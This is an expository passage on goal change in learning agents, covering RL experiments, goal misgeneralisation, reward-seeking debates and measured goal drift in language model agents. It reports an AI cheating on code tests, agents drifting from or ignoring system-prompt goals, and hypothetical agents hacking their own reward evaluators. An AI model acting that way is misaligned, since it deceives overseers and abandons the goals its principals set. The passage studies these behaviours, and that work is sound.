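The fear model could make an agent avoid something for too long. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy spends at most a fraction v of its time in dangerous situations, an agent that learns with fear loses at most λv in reward per step. With λ at 0.5 and v at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. This guarantee is useful only if the best policy rarely comes close to danger, so it helps little in Pommerman, where a good player spends much of its time near live bombs.

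Once the cliff walker stops slipping, its best route runs along the edge for ten squares, each one step from a fall. If the fear model still rates all ten as certain danger, a penalty of half a point per square adds up to 5 points, which outweighs the four steps the edge route saves. The agent would then keep to a longer route.

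## Changed estimates and changed goals

The cliff walker that learns with SARSA keeps well away from the edge at first and later, once it has stopped slipping, walks right beside it. This doesn't show that its goal has changed, because what an agent does depends on what it expects and what it is able to do, as well as on what it is after. A wish to stay safe may best explain the early behaviour, and a wish to save steps may best explain the later behaviour. But to conclude that the goal changed, an observer would also have to assume that the agent's estimates and skill stayed the same. That assumption is false here, because the agent stopped slipping.

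Similarly, when the cautious forager starts visiting the food site, an observer must know that its estimate of the hazard hasn't fallen enough to explain the visits before she can conclude that its payoffs have changed.

A researcher can sometimes hold an agent's estimates fixed and see whether its behaviour still changes. Suppose a forager avoids a feeding site because it estimates a 20% chance of being captured there. The researcher screens off the site so that the forager can learn nothing more about the risk, and keeps it as well fed as before. If it starts visiting anyway, and isn't just following a timer, it has probably come to care more about food or less about capture.

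The argument also has a weakness in its method, because it explains each period separately, and two goals will fit two periods almost automatically. An account with one goal and a falling estimate has to fit both periods with the same payoffs. It also predicts that an attack on the third day will delay the first visit. If the delay occurs, a switch of goals would not explain it.

At least four different changes can alter an agent's apparent goal, and each calls for its own test.

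| What changes | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates or skill | A forager visits a site it used to avoid | Supply the missing information or practice |
| Whether behaviour tracks its outcome | A rat works for food it no longer eats | Make the outcome worthless |
| What the agent pursues in new situations | A game-playing network runs past the coin it learned to fetch | Offer choices in new environments |
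| The reward function | A program that exploded bombs for their own sake starts playing to win | Inspect the source of the reward |

### Supplying the missing information

If a mistaken estimate causes a behaviour, correcting the estimate should end it. If Sally wants her ring but reaches into the wrong box, she will switch boxes when someone tells her where the ring is. If she still reaches into the same box, she probably wants something else in it. A researcher can't tell a foraging animal that the predator has gone, but can let it watch others feed safely.

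A positive result is more informative than a negative one. The forager with the Beta(10,40) prior needs 61 safe observations before it visits. A researcher who stopped after 20, when its estimate was still about 14%, might wrongly conclude that it had no interest in food. Information also can't replace skill. A Pommerman beginner that knows experts survive their bombs will still blow itself up, so the test in that case is to let it practise safely and see whether it then uses bombs.

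### Outcomes that lose their value

Behaviour can also continue after the reason for it has gone. In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published an experiment testing whether rats press a lever for the food it delivers. Their rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing and received another kind free. The experimenters made one of the foods repellent by pairing it with an injection that causes nausea, then gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets. Rats pressed less if they had developed an aversion to the earned food than if they had developed an aversion to the free food.

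The test works because pressing delivers no pellets. If it still delivered the repellent food, any rat could learn to stop by trial and error. Without pellets, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes it ill. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation and call behaviour that passes the test goal-directed.

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 did not. The longer training had made pressing a habit that no longer depended on the food's current value.

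Reinforcement learning offers an explanation. A model-based learner predicts what an action will lead to and evaluates that outcome, while a model-free learner stores only a value for the action itself. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) points out that model-based reasoning takes far more computation and that people seem to use it for only some of their decisions.

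Suppose a pellet is worth 1 during training and −1 after the illness. The model-based learner predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, values the pellet at −1 and stops pressing. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 1 for pressing, so it keeps pressing. If pressing produced pellets again and the learning rate were 0.1, the stored value would fall to 0.8 after one press and 0.62 after two, and would drop below zero only after the seventh.

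An observer who sees a heavily trained rat press the lever would say that it wants the pellets, even though it would refuse them if they came. The rat's apparent goal has stayed the same while the cause of its behaviour has changed. When the rat finally stops pressing, the observer may make the opposite mistake and think that it has just lost its taste for the food, when that happened much earlier.

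### Motivation drift and representation drift

The devaluation test can show that an outcome no longer drives a behaviour, but not what has replaced it. Herd and colleagues borrow an example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. If the person originally helped in order to reach heaven, losing their faith devalues that outcome, yet they keep helping. Helping may have become a habit, or the person may now value it for its own sake. Leaving the church could show which, because someone who gives only when a collection plate comes round will probably stop, while someone who cares about the poor will look for another way to help.

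Herd and colleagues call an actual change in what an agent wants motivation drift. They propose that it happens by association, as things that reliably predict reward become rewarding themselves. For example, people first pursue money for what it buys, and some later pursue it for its own sake. This could be dangerous in an artificial agent, because its designer may not be able to foresee which associations it will form. The obvious remedy is to fix the goal in advance and make the agent work out each time how an action would serve it.

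This remedy leads to another problem, which they call representation drift. An agent that keeps learning keeps revising the concepts used to state its goal. A person who wants to protect pets might decide that cows are pets too. A machine with the fixed goal of making people happy might at first do so in ordinary ways, then learn more about happiness and conclude that it should forcibly give people heroin.

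Representation drift doesn't fit neatly into any one of the four kinds of change, so an observer has to find out where the reward is computed to classify a case of it. If a person decides whether the machine has succeeded, a new concept of happiness changes only the machine's estimate of what will earn reward, and the person's verdicts can correct that estimate. If the machine judges its own success, the new concept changes what it is rewarded for, even though nobody has edited the goal.

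Herd and colleagues conclude that designers face a dilemma. Letting values spread by association allows motivation drift, but it also makes an agent less vulnerable to a change in any single concept. For example, a former Christian can still care about the poor after losing the belief that led to that concern. Fixed goals prevent this drift but leave the agent more vulnerable to a change in a single concept. The chapter relies on reasoning and everyday examples rather than experiments, so it shows that these changes are possible but not how often they occur.

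### Goals that come apart in new places

In other cases the goal doesn't change, and the observer was wrong about it from the start. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent meets situations unlike those it trained on (out-of-distribution situations) and competently pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

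Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

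The agent's network was the same in training and in the new levels, although someone who watched both might say that its goal had changed from collecting coins to running right. It had learned something that brought it to the coin as long as the coin was at the end of the level, so an observer could not distinguish the two goals by watching it in training. The same ambiguity affects any method that infers a reward function from behaviour. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

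In the other experiments, agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. One agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape. A third earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

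A network that breaks down in a new place also earns little reward, so Langosco and colleagues needed a definition that excludes this case. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some reward function and one in which it is a "device" that follows a rule without pursuing anything. For each explanation, they average the probability of the path over many possible reward functions or rules. If the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation, they count the agent as having misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to a policy that kept going to the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

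It is also unclear whether the CoinRun agent has a single goal. The training method, PPO, connects an actor, which chooses the moves, to a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. If it had been heading for the place the critic rated highest, it would have stopped beside the wall. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to predict reward beside the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

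The critic's prediction is an estimate, and it is wrong in the new levels. If the agent had continued to learn there, both parts might have learned to track the coin. Whether to call this a wrong estimate or a wrong goal therefore depends partly on whether the agent is still learning. A network that has stopped learning can't correct its mistaken estimates, so they direct its behaviour much as a different goal would.

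### Training on one goal and then another

Developers usually train large AI systems in several stages, each with its own objective. If a later stage rewards something new, the new goal might replace the old one or be added to it. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents small enough to train hundreds of them.

Brown and Young's agents moved through random mazes on an 8-by-8 grid to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made twelve possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent and trained every copy on one of the eight red or black goals. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Further agents trained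 with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298.

To find out what the agents had come to pursue, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, although their training hadn't taught them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding pairs where the agent had hardly any preference, the scores correctly predicted which object it reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.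 The scores could not have predicted this well unless an agent that preferred A to B and B to C usually also preferred A to C.

The preferences depended on which features the networks picked up most easily. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross sought out crosses, but one trained on a red diamond sought out red things. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence. In the experiment with the yellow gem, colour had mattered more than shape. The networks and images were different, so the two results are compatible, but they make it hard to predict which feature a new network will follow.

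An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. An observer who saw it only in mazes with a red cross might think the new goal had replaced the old one.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what an agent learned in the second. When an agent trained on a red diamond moved on to a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a light already signals food, and a tone then sounds whenever the light comes on, the animal learns little about the tone. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

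### A model with ten hidden numbers

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The model replaces the networks' 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten, the total number of colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change those ten. They call the method latent policy gradients.

In the simplest version, each of the ten numbers is the value of one feature, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. An agent alone in a maze with that object reaches it with probability

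p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ)

so an object worth 0 has a 50% chance and one worth 2 has about 88%. If there are two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio of eᵛ for the first, eᵛ for the second, and 1.

The model then simulates training. It repeatedly adjusts the feature values in the direction that most increases

p + τh(p)

Here p is the chance of reaching the goal, h(p) measures how random the outcome is, and τ is a positive number that sets the weight given to randomness. The second term stops the goal's value from growing past 1/τ, whereas without it the value would keep growing as long as training continued. The second stage of the simulation starts from the final values of the first.

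Suppose all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and τ is 0.5, so that training stops when the goal is worth 2. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 1 each. When training switches to a red cross, the new goal is already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.5 each to red and cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
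| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

This small example reproduces the main findings. Diamond keeps its value through the second stage because nothing in that stage lowers it. Red gains value from the repetition, and cross gains only half as much as it would have without the earlier training. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, all four features would have ended at 1 in either order.

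The agent from the third row now enters a maze with a blue diamond, worth 1, and a black cross, worth 0.5. The model predicts that the agent will reach the diamond first 51% of the time and the cross first 31% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching a cross.

The full model drops the assumption that all features are equally easy to learn. A table of 55 numbers sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. Brown and Young fitted these numbers, together with τ and a common starting value, to the choices of all the agents. In the fitted model, cross gained value about twice as fast as red and more than five times as fast as black. Crosses are so easy to learn that a real agent might prefer the black cross where the simplified agent prefers the diamond.

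The model predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of the clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded runs where the agent reached neither object. On their main measure of error, the model closed about 89% of the gap between random guessing and the best possible score for a model that adds up feature values. A version that used only the last stage of training closed about 67%, which is good evidence that the earlier stage matters. The model also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents.

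The evidence on order is weaker. A version of the model that assumed the agent had trained on both goals at the same time did almost as well as the full model, closing 88% of the gap. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but small effect on preferences overall, and that their model may not fully describe this effect.

A toy maze is useful because researchers can vary the training history while keeping everything else the same, which they can rarely do with large systems. The experiment shows that a network can master a new goal and still pursue the old one when it can. How strong the effect would be elsewhere remains unclear, because Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm, at most two stages and a single run for each agent. They also note that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals. The objects suited a model that adds up features,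 and such a model may fail for goals that don't divide neatly into features. Language models pose a further difficulty because their behaviour can also drift within a single conversation, without any training.

### Inspecting the source of the reward

In Brown and Young's second stage, the reward function did change, because the researchers started to reward a different object. The change is written in the program, so nobody needs to infer it from behaviour. The same is true of the Pommerman agent whose exploration reward fades as more enemies die. For software, reading the code that computes the reward is the most direct of the four tests.

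The code shows the reward, however, and the agent's behaviour may not yet reflect it. When the researchers switch the goal from a diamond to a cross, the agent keeps seeking diamonds until training changes its network. If the agent has stopped learning, a new reward function has no effect on its behaviour. The earlier preference can also outlast the reward that produced it, as it did in the mazes.

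An experimenter can't inspect an animal's reward function, but can get evidence about it by offering the outcome directly. If a rat refuses a pellet in its home cage, where eating takes no effort and carries no risk, the refusal probably isn't due to its estimates of danger or its level of skill. Hunger complicates the test because it can change the value of a meal without changing the rule that assigns that value. To check for this, the experimenter can feed the animal and see whether its old behaviour returns.

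A sufficiently capable machine might also change the source of its reward. Herd and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In motivation hacking, the agent alters the system that evaluates its actions so that it signals success whatever happens. In representation hacking, the agent changes what it perceives or believes so that its goals merely seem fulfilled. For example, an agent that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

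An imaginary implant illustrates motivation hacking. It would give a person lasting joy, with none of the drawbacks of drugs, but would make all their present goals seem unimportant. Someone who chooses whatever brings the most total future reward would accept the implant, while someone who judges the future by their present goals would refuse it, because those goals would go unfulfilled. Which of the two a trained agent would resemble is disputed.

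### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Reward and task completion always go together in training, so testing for this requires a new environment where the agent must choose between them. For instance, a robot that has learned to put rubbish in a bin might have to choose between binning some rubbish with the reward switched off and pressing the button that delivers the reward.

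Turner expects the robot to choose the rubbish, because reward has strengthened that behaviour. The robot has never pressed the button, so training hasn't strengthened a tendency to press it. A robot that understood its own training might even avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer cleans up.

Training selects for agents that earn high reward, but according to the essay this need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies it. In the mazes with red doors, for instance, an agent that wants reward would score the same as one that wants doors or red things. The essay also gives the example of evolution, which selected for genes that spread but did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes.

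This reply shows that training doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. If several aims earn the same reward, the outcome depends on which of them the network learns most easily, as it did with crosses and black objects in the mazes. For a robot that starts from nothing, rubbish may well be easier to learn about than reward. But a language model has usually read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training has existing ideas about reward to strengthen. Turner acknowledges in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

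A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without predicting what its actions will lead to. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and considers reward to be the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that plans by calculating expected reward, like the forager, seems to support Gwern's view. The CoinRun agent supports Turner's, since it runs past a coin worth 10. But this is weak evidence against reward-seeking, because the critic had learned to predict reward at the end wall, and a network that sees only the screen can't find out that this prediction is wrong.

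The goals of current systems are hard to infer from their behaviour. In a review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that reward isn't the target by definition, but thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He cites Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic language model from 2025 that sometimes cheated on the tests meant to check its code. Such a model may be seeking reward, or it may have learned to make tests pass, which earned reward in training. Only a case in which the model could pass the tests without receiving the reward, or receive the reward without passing the tests, could distinguish the two.

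Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* (2025) separates target states, the situations an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, the quantity the agent uses to judge how valuable a situation is. The essay treats the output of the reward function as a reinforcement learner's success metric. It agrees with Turner that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward as a target state, but argues that an agent still learning has to weigh what it can get now against what it might find out, and needs a common measure to do so.

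The forager that loses food on its early visits to find out whether a site is good fits this description, because its plan is worthwhile only when the reward is totalled over all its days. The argument is less convincing for simpler learners. An agent that moves at random on one step in ten also gains information, but it doesn't weigh one outcome against another. Reward changes its estimates, but the agent doesn't try to obtain reward.

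When the cautious forager begins to visit the food site, its target state changes but its success metric doesn't. On Turner's account, what matters is what the forager's internal computations steer towards, and we can't determine that from the reward function alone. The distinction matters in practice because the reward function of Brown and Young's agents switched completely from one object to another, but what the agents pursued changed only in part.

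## How language model agents change with experience

Brown and Young's agents pursued something new only after further training had changed their networks. A language model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its behaviour can change within an afternoon even though its network stays the same, because it has other places to record what has happened.

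The context is the text that the model reads each time it produces output. It contains the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools the agent has used. Notes are files that the agent writes during one task and reads into its context during a later one. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the network, and only training changes them.

| Where the experience is | How long a change lasts | How to undo it |
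|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of it | Delete the text or start a new conversation |
| Notes | Until someone edits or deletes the file | Correct or delete the file |
| Weights | Through every later conversation, until training changes them again | Restore an earlier copy of the network |

An observer can use the last column to test where a change in behaviour came from. Suppose a coding agent has stopped using a certain tool. If it uses the tool again in a new conversation, the cause was probably in its old context. If it starts again only when someone empties its notes, the cause was in the notes. If it still avoids the tool with no notes and a fresh context, the cause is in the weights. Because language models act partly at random, the observer needs to repeat each step several times.

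### Learning with frozen weights

A network can learn while its weights stay frozen if it carries information from one step to the next in some other way. Recurrent networks do this with an internal state, a set of numbers they update at every step. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to choose repeatedly between two options, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and otherwise gave 0. For each episode, the researchers drew both probabilities at random between 0 and 1, kept them fixed for 100 trials, then reset the network's internal state. At each trial, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the trial number. Training adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes to increase the total reward.

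A network that always chose the same option would earn 0.5 per choice on average, because that option is good in some episodes and bad in others. An agent that knew the better option from the start would earn 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The network can make up part of this difference only by using the rewards from earlier in the same episode. Training therefore strengthens weights that record those rewards in the internal state and make later choices depend on them.

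The forager example shows that a good record would contain both an estimate of how often each option pays out and the amount of evidence behind it. A Bayesian learner starts each option at Beta(1,1), which treats all payout probabilities as equally likely and gives an estimate of 1/2. If option 1 pays out on the first try, its estimate rises to 2/3, so the learner chooses it again. If it then pays nothing, its estimate falls back to 1/2, the same as option 2's. With 98 choices left, the learner should now try option 2, because it knows less about that option and has more to gain from learning about it.

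Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such problems, though more than the method they used as the optimal benchmark. These figures average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical network would have done worse. A network trained without the reward among its inputs performed at chance.

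The frozen network is a learning agent by the test for fixed policies, because two copies with identical weights will choose differently on the twentieth trial if they have been rewarded for different options. When the researchers reset a copy's internal state, it loses everything it has learned about its two options, but the ability to learn about new ones remains in the weights. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the slow adjustment of the weights the outer loop and the fast learning in the internal state the inner loop.

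*RL²* (2016) introduced a similar method in the same month. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network's weights change only once every K episodes of the same problem, and training aims to maximise the total reward over all K. This favours early exploration that increases the total, just as a forager with many days left has a reason to accept some early losses.

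### What training teaches the learner to expect

The problems a network is trained on act as its prior. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two options were linked so that p₁ was always 1 − p₂, and poor results from option 1 were evidence that option 2 was good. Networks trained on linked options did better on linked options than networks trained on independent options, but worse on independent options. An observer who didn't know about the training might think that a network trained on linked options gave up on options too easily.

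Wang and colleagues also built a task in which an agent chose five times among eleven options. One option, picked at random in each episode, paid 5, and nine others paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which option paid 5. Choosing the eleventh option first earns 0.55 on average and then 5 on each of the four remaining choices, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten one by one until finding the best earns an average of only 11. The trained network chose the eleventh option first and then the one that paid 5. Someone who saw only its first choice would think it preferred the worst option.

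A trained network can itself learn in a different way from the algorithm that trained it. In another task, one choice usually led to room A and occasionally to room B, while a second choice usually led to B and occasionally to A. Suppose the first choice happens to lead to B, and B gives a reward. A model-free learner repeats the first choice because a reward followed it, whereas a model-based learner switches to the second, which leads to B more often. The network switched, although Wang and colleagues had trained it with a model-free algorithm. They caution that this pattern has other possible explanations.

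Unlike the CoinRun agent, Wang and colleagues' network receives each reward as an input, so it can adjust its choices when the better option changes between episodes.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined how close such networks come to Bayesian updating. They used ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two options, all simple enough that they could calculate the best possible behaviour. In every task, the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian solution. Their networks for the two-option tasks were larger than Wang and colleagues' and made only 20 choices per episode, which may explain why they came closer to the optimum.

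For two options that pay 1 or 0, a Bayesian learner has to remember only four counts, the successes and failures of each option. Mikulik and colleagues trained one network to translate these counts into the recurrent network's internal state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The translated states led to choices similar to those from the original states. Similarity between the states is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often scored about as well on it. Even an untrained recurrent network keeps a scrambled record of its inputs, and a good translation network can recover the counts from it.

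A Bayesian learner of this kind optimises only for average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changing the training can make a network sensitive to risk and to situations where it lacks knowledge. Training can therefore give a frozen network both a prior and an attitude to risk. An observer would have the same trouble telling them apart that Shen and Dayan had with timid mice.

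### Learning from outcomes or copying actions

A language model with frozen weights can in principle learn in the same way, because its context contains its earlier actions and what followed them. But developers first train language models to predict text, and text usually continues as it began. The model may therefore use the outcomes of its past actions to estimate which action is best, or it may simply continue the pattern of those actions.

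A researcher can test whether a model learns from rewards or copies past actions by giving it a record in which the two lead to different choices. Suppose the record shows an agent choosing option A twenty times for four rewards and option B twice for two rewards. Starting from Beta(1,1), a Bayesian learner estimates the chance of reward as 5/22, or 23%, for A and 3/4 for B, so it chooses B. A model that copied the frequencies in the record would choose A 91% of the time. If the researcher then swapped the rewards but left the actions unchanged, only the learner would change its choice.

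Testing exploration requires a different record of past rewards. Suppose A has paid out six times in ten and B is untried, so their estimated chances of paying out are 58% and 50%. An agent that considers only the next reward will always choose A, but one with many choices left should try B at least once. A model that sticks with A may have learned well from its rewards and still explore too little.

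The researcher should score the model's choices and not its explanations, since the language model that steered a simulated mouse wrote about caution but did not move cautiously. An agent may also go wrong because a long context has weakened the influence of its instructions, even if it neither learns from outcomes nor copies its earlier actions.

### Goal drift under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. They used a system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of everything else, to instruct the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but contained no direct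 order to change. The drift score was the fall, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its instructed goal. If an agent put 80% into them without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

All four models, versions of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, drifted when given a plain statement of the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the system prompt stated that this was the agent's only goal and that the agent should ignore the alternative completely.

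This pattern is at least partly consistent with the agent updating its estimate of what its employer wants. A human fund manager who received such emails might reasonably conclude that her employer cared about emissions. If the agent drifted for the same reason, a prompt that rules out this interpretation should stop the drift, and it nearly did. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, for example towards pension funds, also worked better than blunt demands for change. The agent can learn what its employer wants only from words in its context, whereas the forager's estimate of the hazard depends on what the predator does.

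Arike and colleagues found a different kind of drift when they told agents to pursue profit temporarily, then return to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases, even with the strict prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and after 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) it showed only a slight failure to sell the old ones. The other models also failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought the wrong ones.

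The researchers then tested whether the agents drifted because they had lost track of an instruction far back in the text. If so, any text of the same length should have had the same effect. They replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone explains little of it. The test is imperfect because a repeated token is easier to ignore than real messages, which compete with the instruction.

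To test for imitation, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's own replies during the profit phase with random strings and kept the user's messages. The more nonsense replies the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. Models that had drifted most in the original experiment also tended to decline most in this one, but most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. The experiment shows that old replies can displace instructions, but an agent that copies nonsense fails at every goal, so the results don't show that profit-seeking spreads in the same way.

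At the end of each run with both a goal switch and pressure, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named a goal at odds with its instructions in a large majority of these runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Since the problem also affected how GPT-4o mini described its task, it was probably more than a habit of buying certain stocks.

### Taking over another agent's transcript

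By 2026 this test had become too easy for newer models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 steps, all the newer models showed little or no drift, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model continue from its transcript for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure from a clean start, kept drifting. Versions that write out their reasoning before they act resisted better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often named the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer takeover test that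 included a change of goal.

Imitation explains much of this better than an updated estimate does. So would a model's assumption that it should stay consistent with what it appears to have done already. The newer models ignored the same kind of pressure when they had no transcript, and the transcript mainly added a record of an agent giving in.

The models inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, however, and the portfolio belongs to the present situation. In the longer test, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Suppose an agent takes over thirty equal investments in the wrong stocks, makes ten equal investments in the right ones and sells nothing. If prices don't change, a quarter of the portfolio is now right. The drift score is

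0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong)/total

which comes to 0.75, although every purchase since the takeover followed the instructions. Giving a model the same portfolio without the transcript would show how much of the drift comes from the text.

The failure to sell also depended partly on the prompt's wording. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Most other models improved slightly or not at all with this wording.

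Menon and colleagues also tested the models on their own transcripts. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Claude switched reliably when it reasoned first. The models that didn't switch may have overlooked the edit or taken the 15 steps of profit-seeking as evidence of what the user wanted, but their behaviour would look like disobedience to someone who saw only the new prompt and the trades.

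How strictly a model obeys its system prompt doesn't predict how well it resists drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the worst at recovering from a transcript. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they had coped well with the edited prompt.

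The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, the system prompt instructed agents to put insured patients first, while reports of deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to put the sickest first. Most models that took over from an agent that had drifted from this instruction soon returned to following it. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier. An agent can also re-sort a queue in one step, whereas it has to sell a portfolio stock by stock.

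### Drift that levels off

Drift need not keep growing as a conversation gets longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied small and medium-sized models that played customers in simulated conversations about shopping and flights. At each turn, they compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had been given the customer's original goal. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range throughout the conversations. When the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, the average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of the replies rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

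If repeating an instruction restores a model's earlier behaviour, the instruction had probably lost some of its influence, since a reminder adds no information about the goal except that it still applies. The change could still reflect an updated estimate of the goal, because even a person who hears an instruction repeated may conclude that the speaker really means it.

Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force keeps drift near a stable level. They tested this on a writing task with strict rules and increasingly contrary requests. They fitted the change in divergence, D, from one turn to the next as a + bD. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. This level was 20.4 for the smaller of two Llama models, and 17.6 with reminders. For the larger model it was 14.8, and reminders raised it slightly to 15.7.

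A negative b is weaker evidence than it seems that something pulls divergence back to a stable level. Under the fitted rule, the next divergence is a + (1 + b)D, where D is the current divergence. When b is −1, the next divergence doesn't depend on the current one. Values that vary at random around a fixed level would also give a b of −1, with no force pulling them back. For the larger Llama model, b was −1.05. For the smaller one with reminders, it was −2.44, which would make each departure from the balance point reverse direction and become 1.44 times as large on the next turn, so the level wouldn't be stable. These estimates are unreliable because each conversation had only eight turns.

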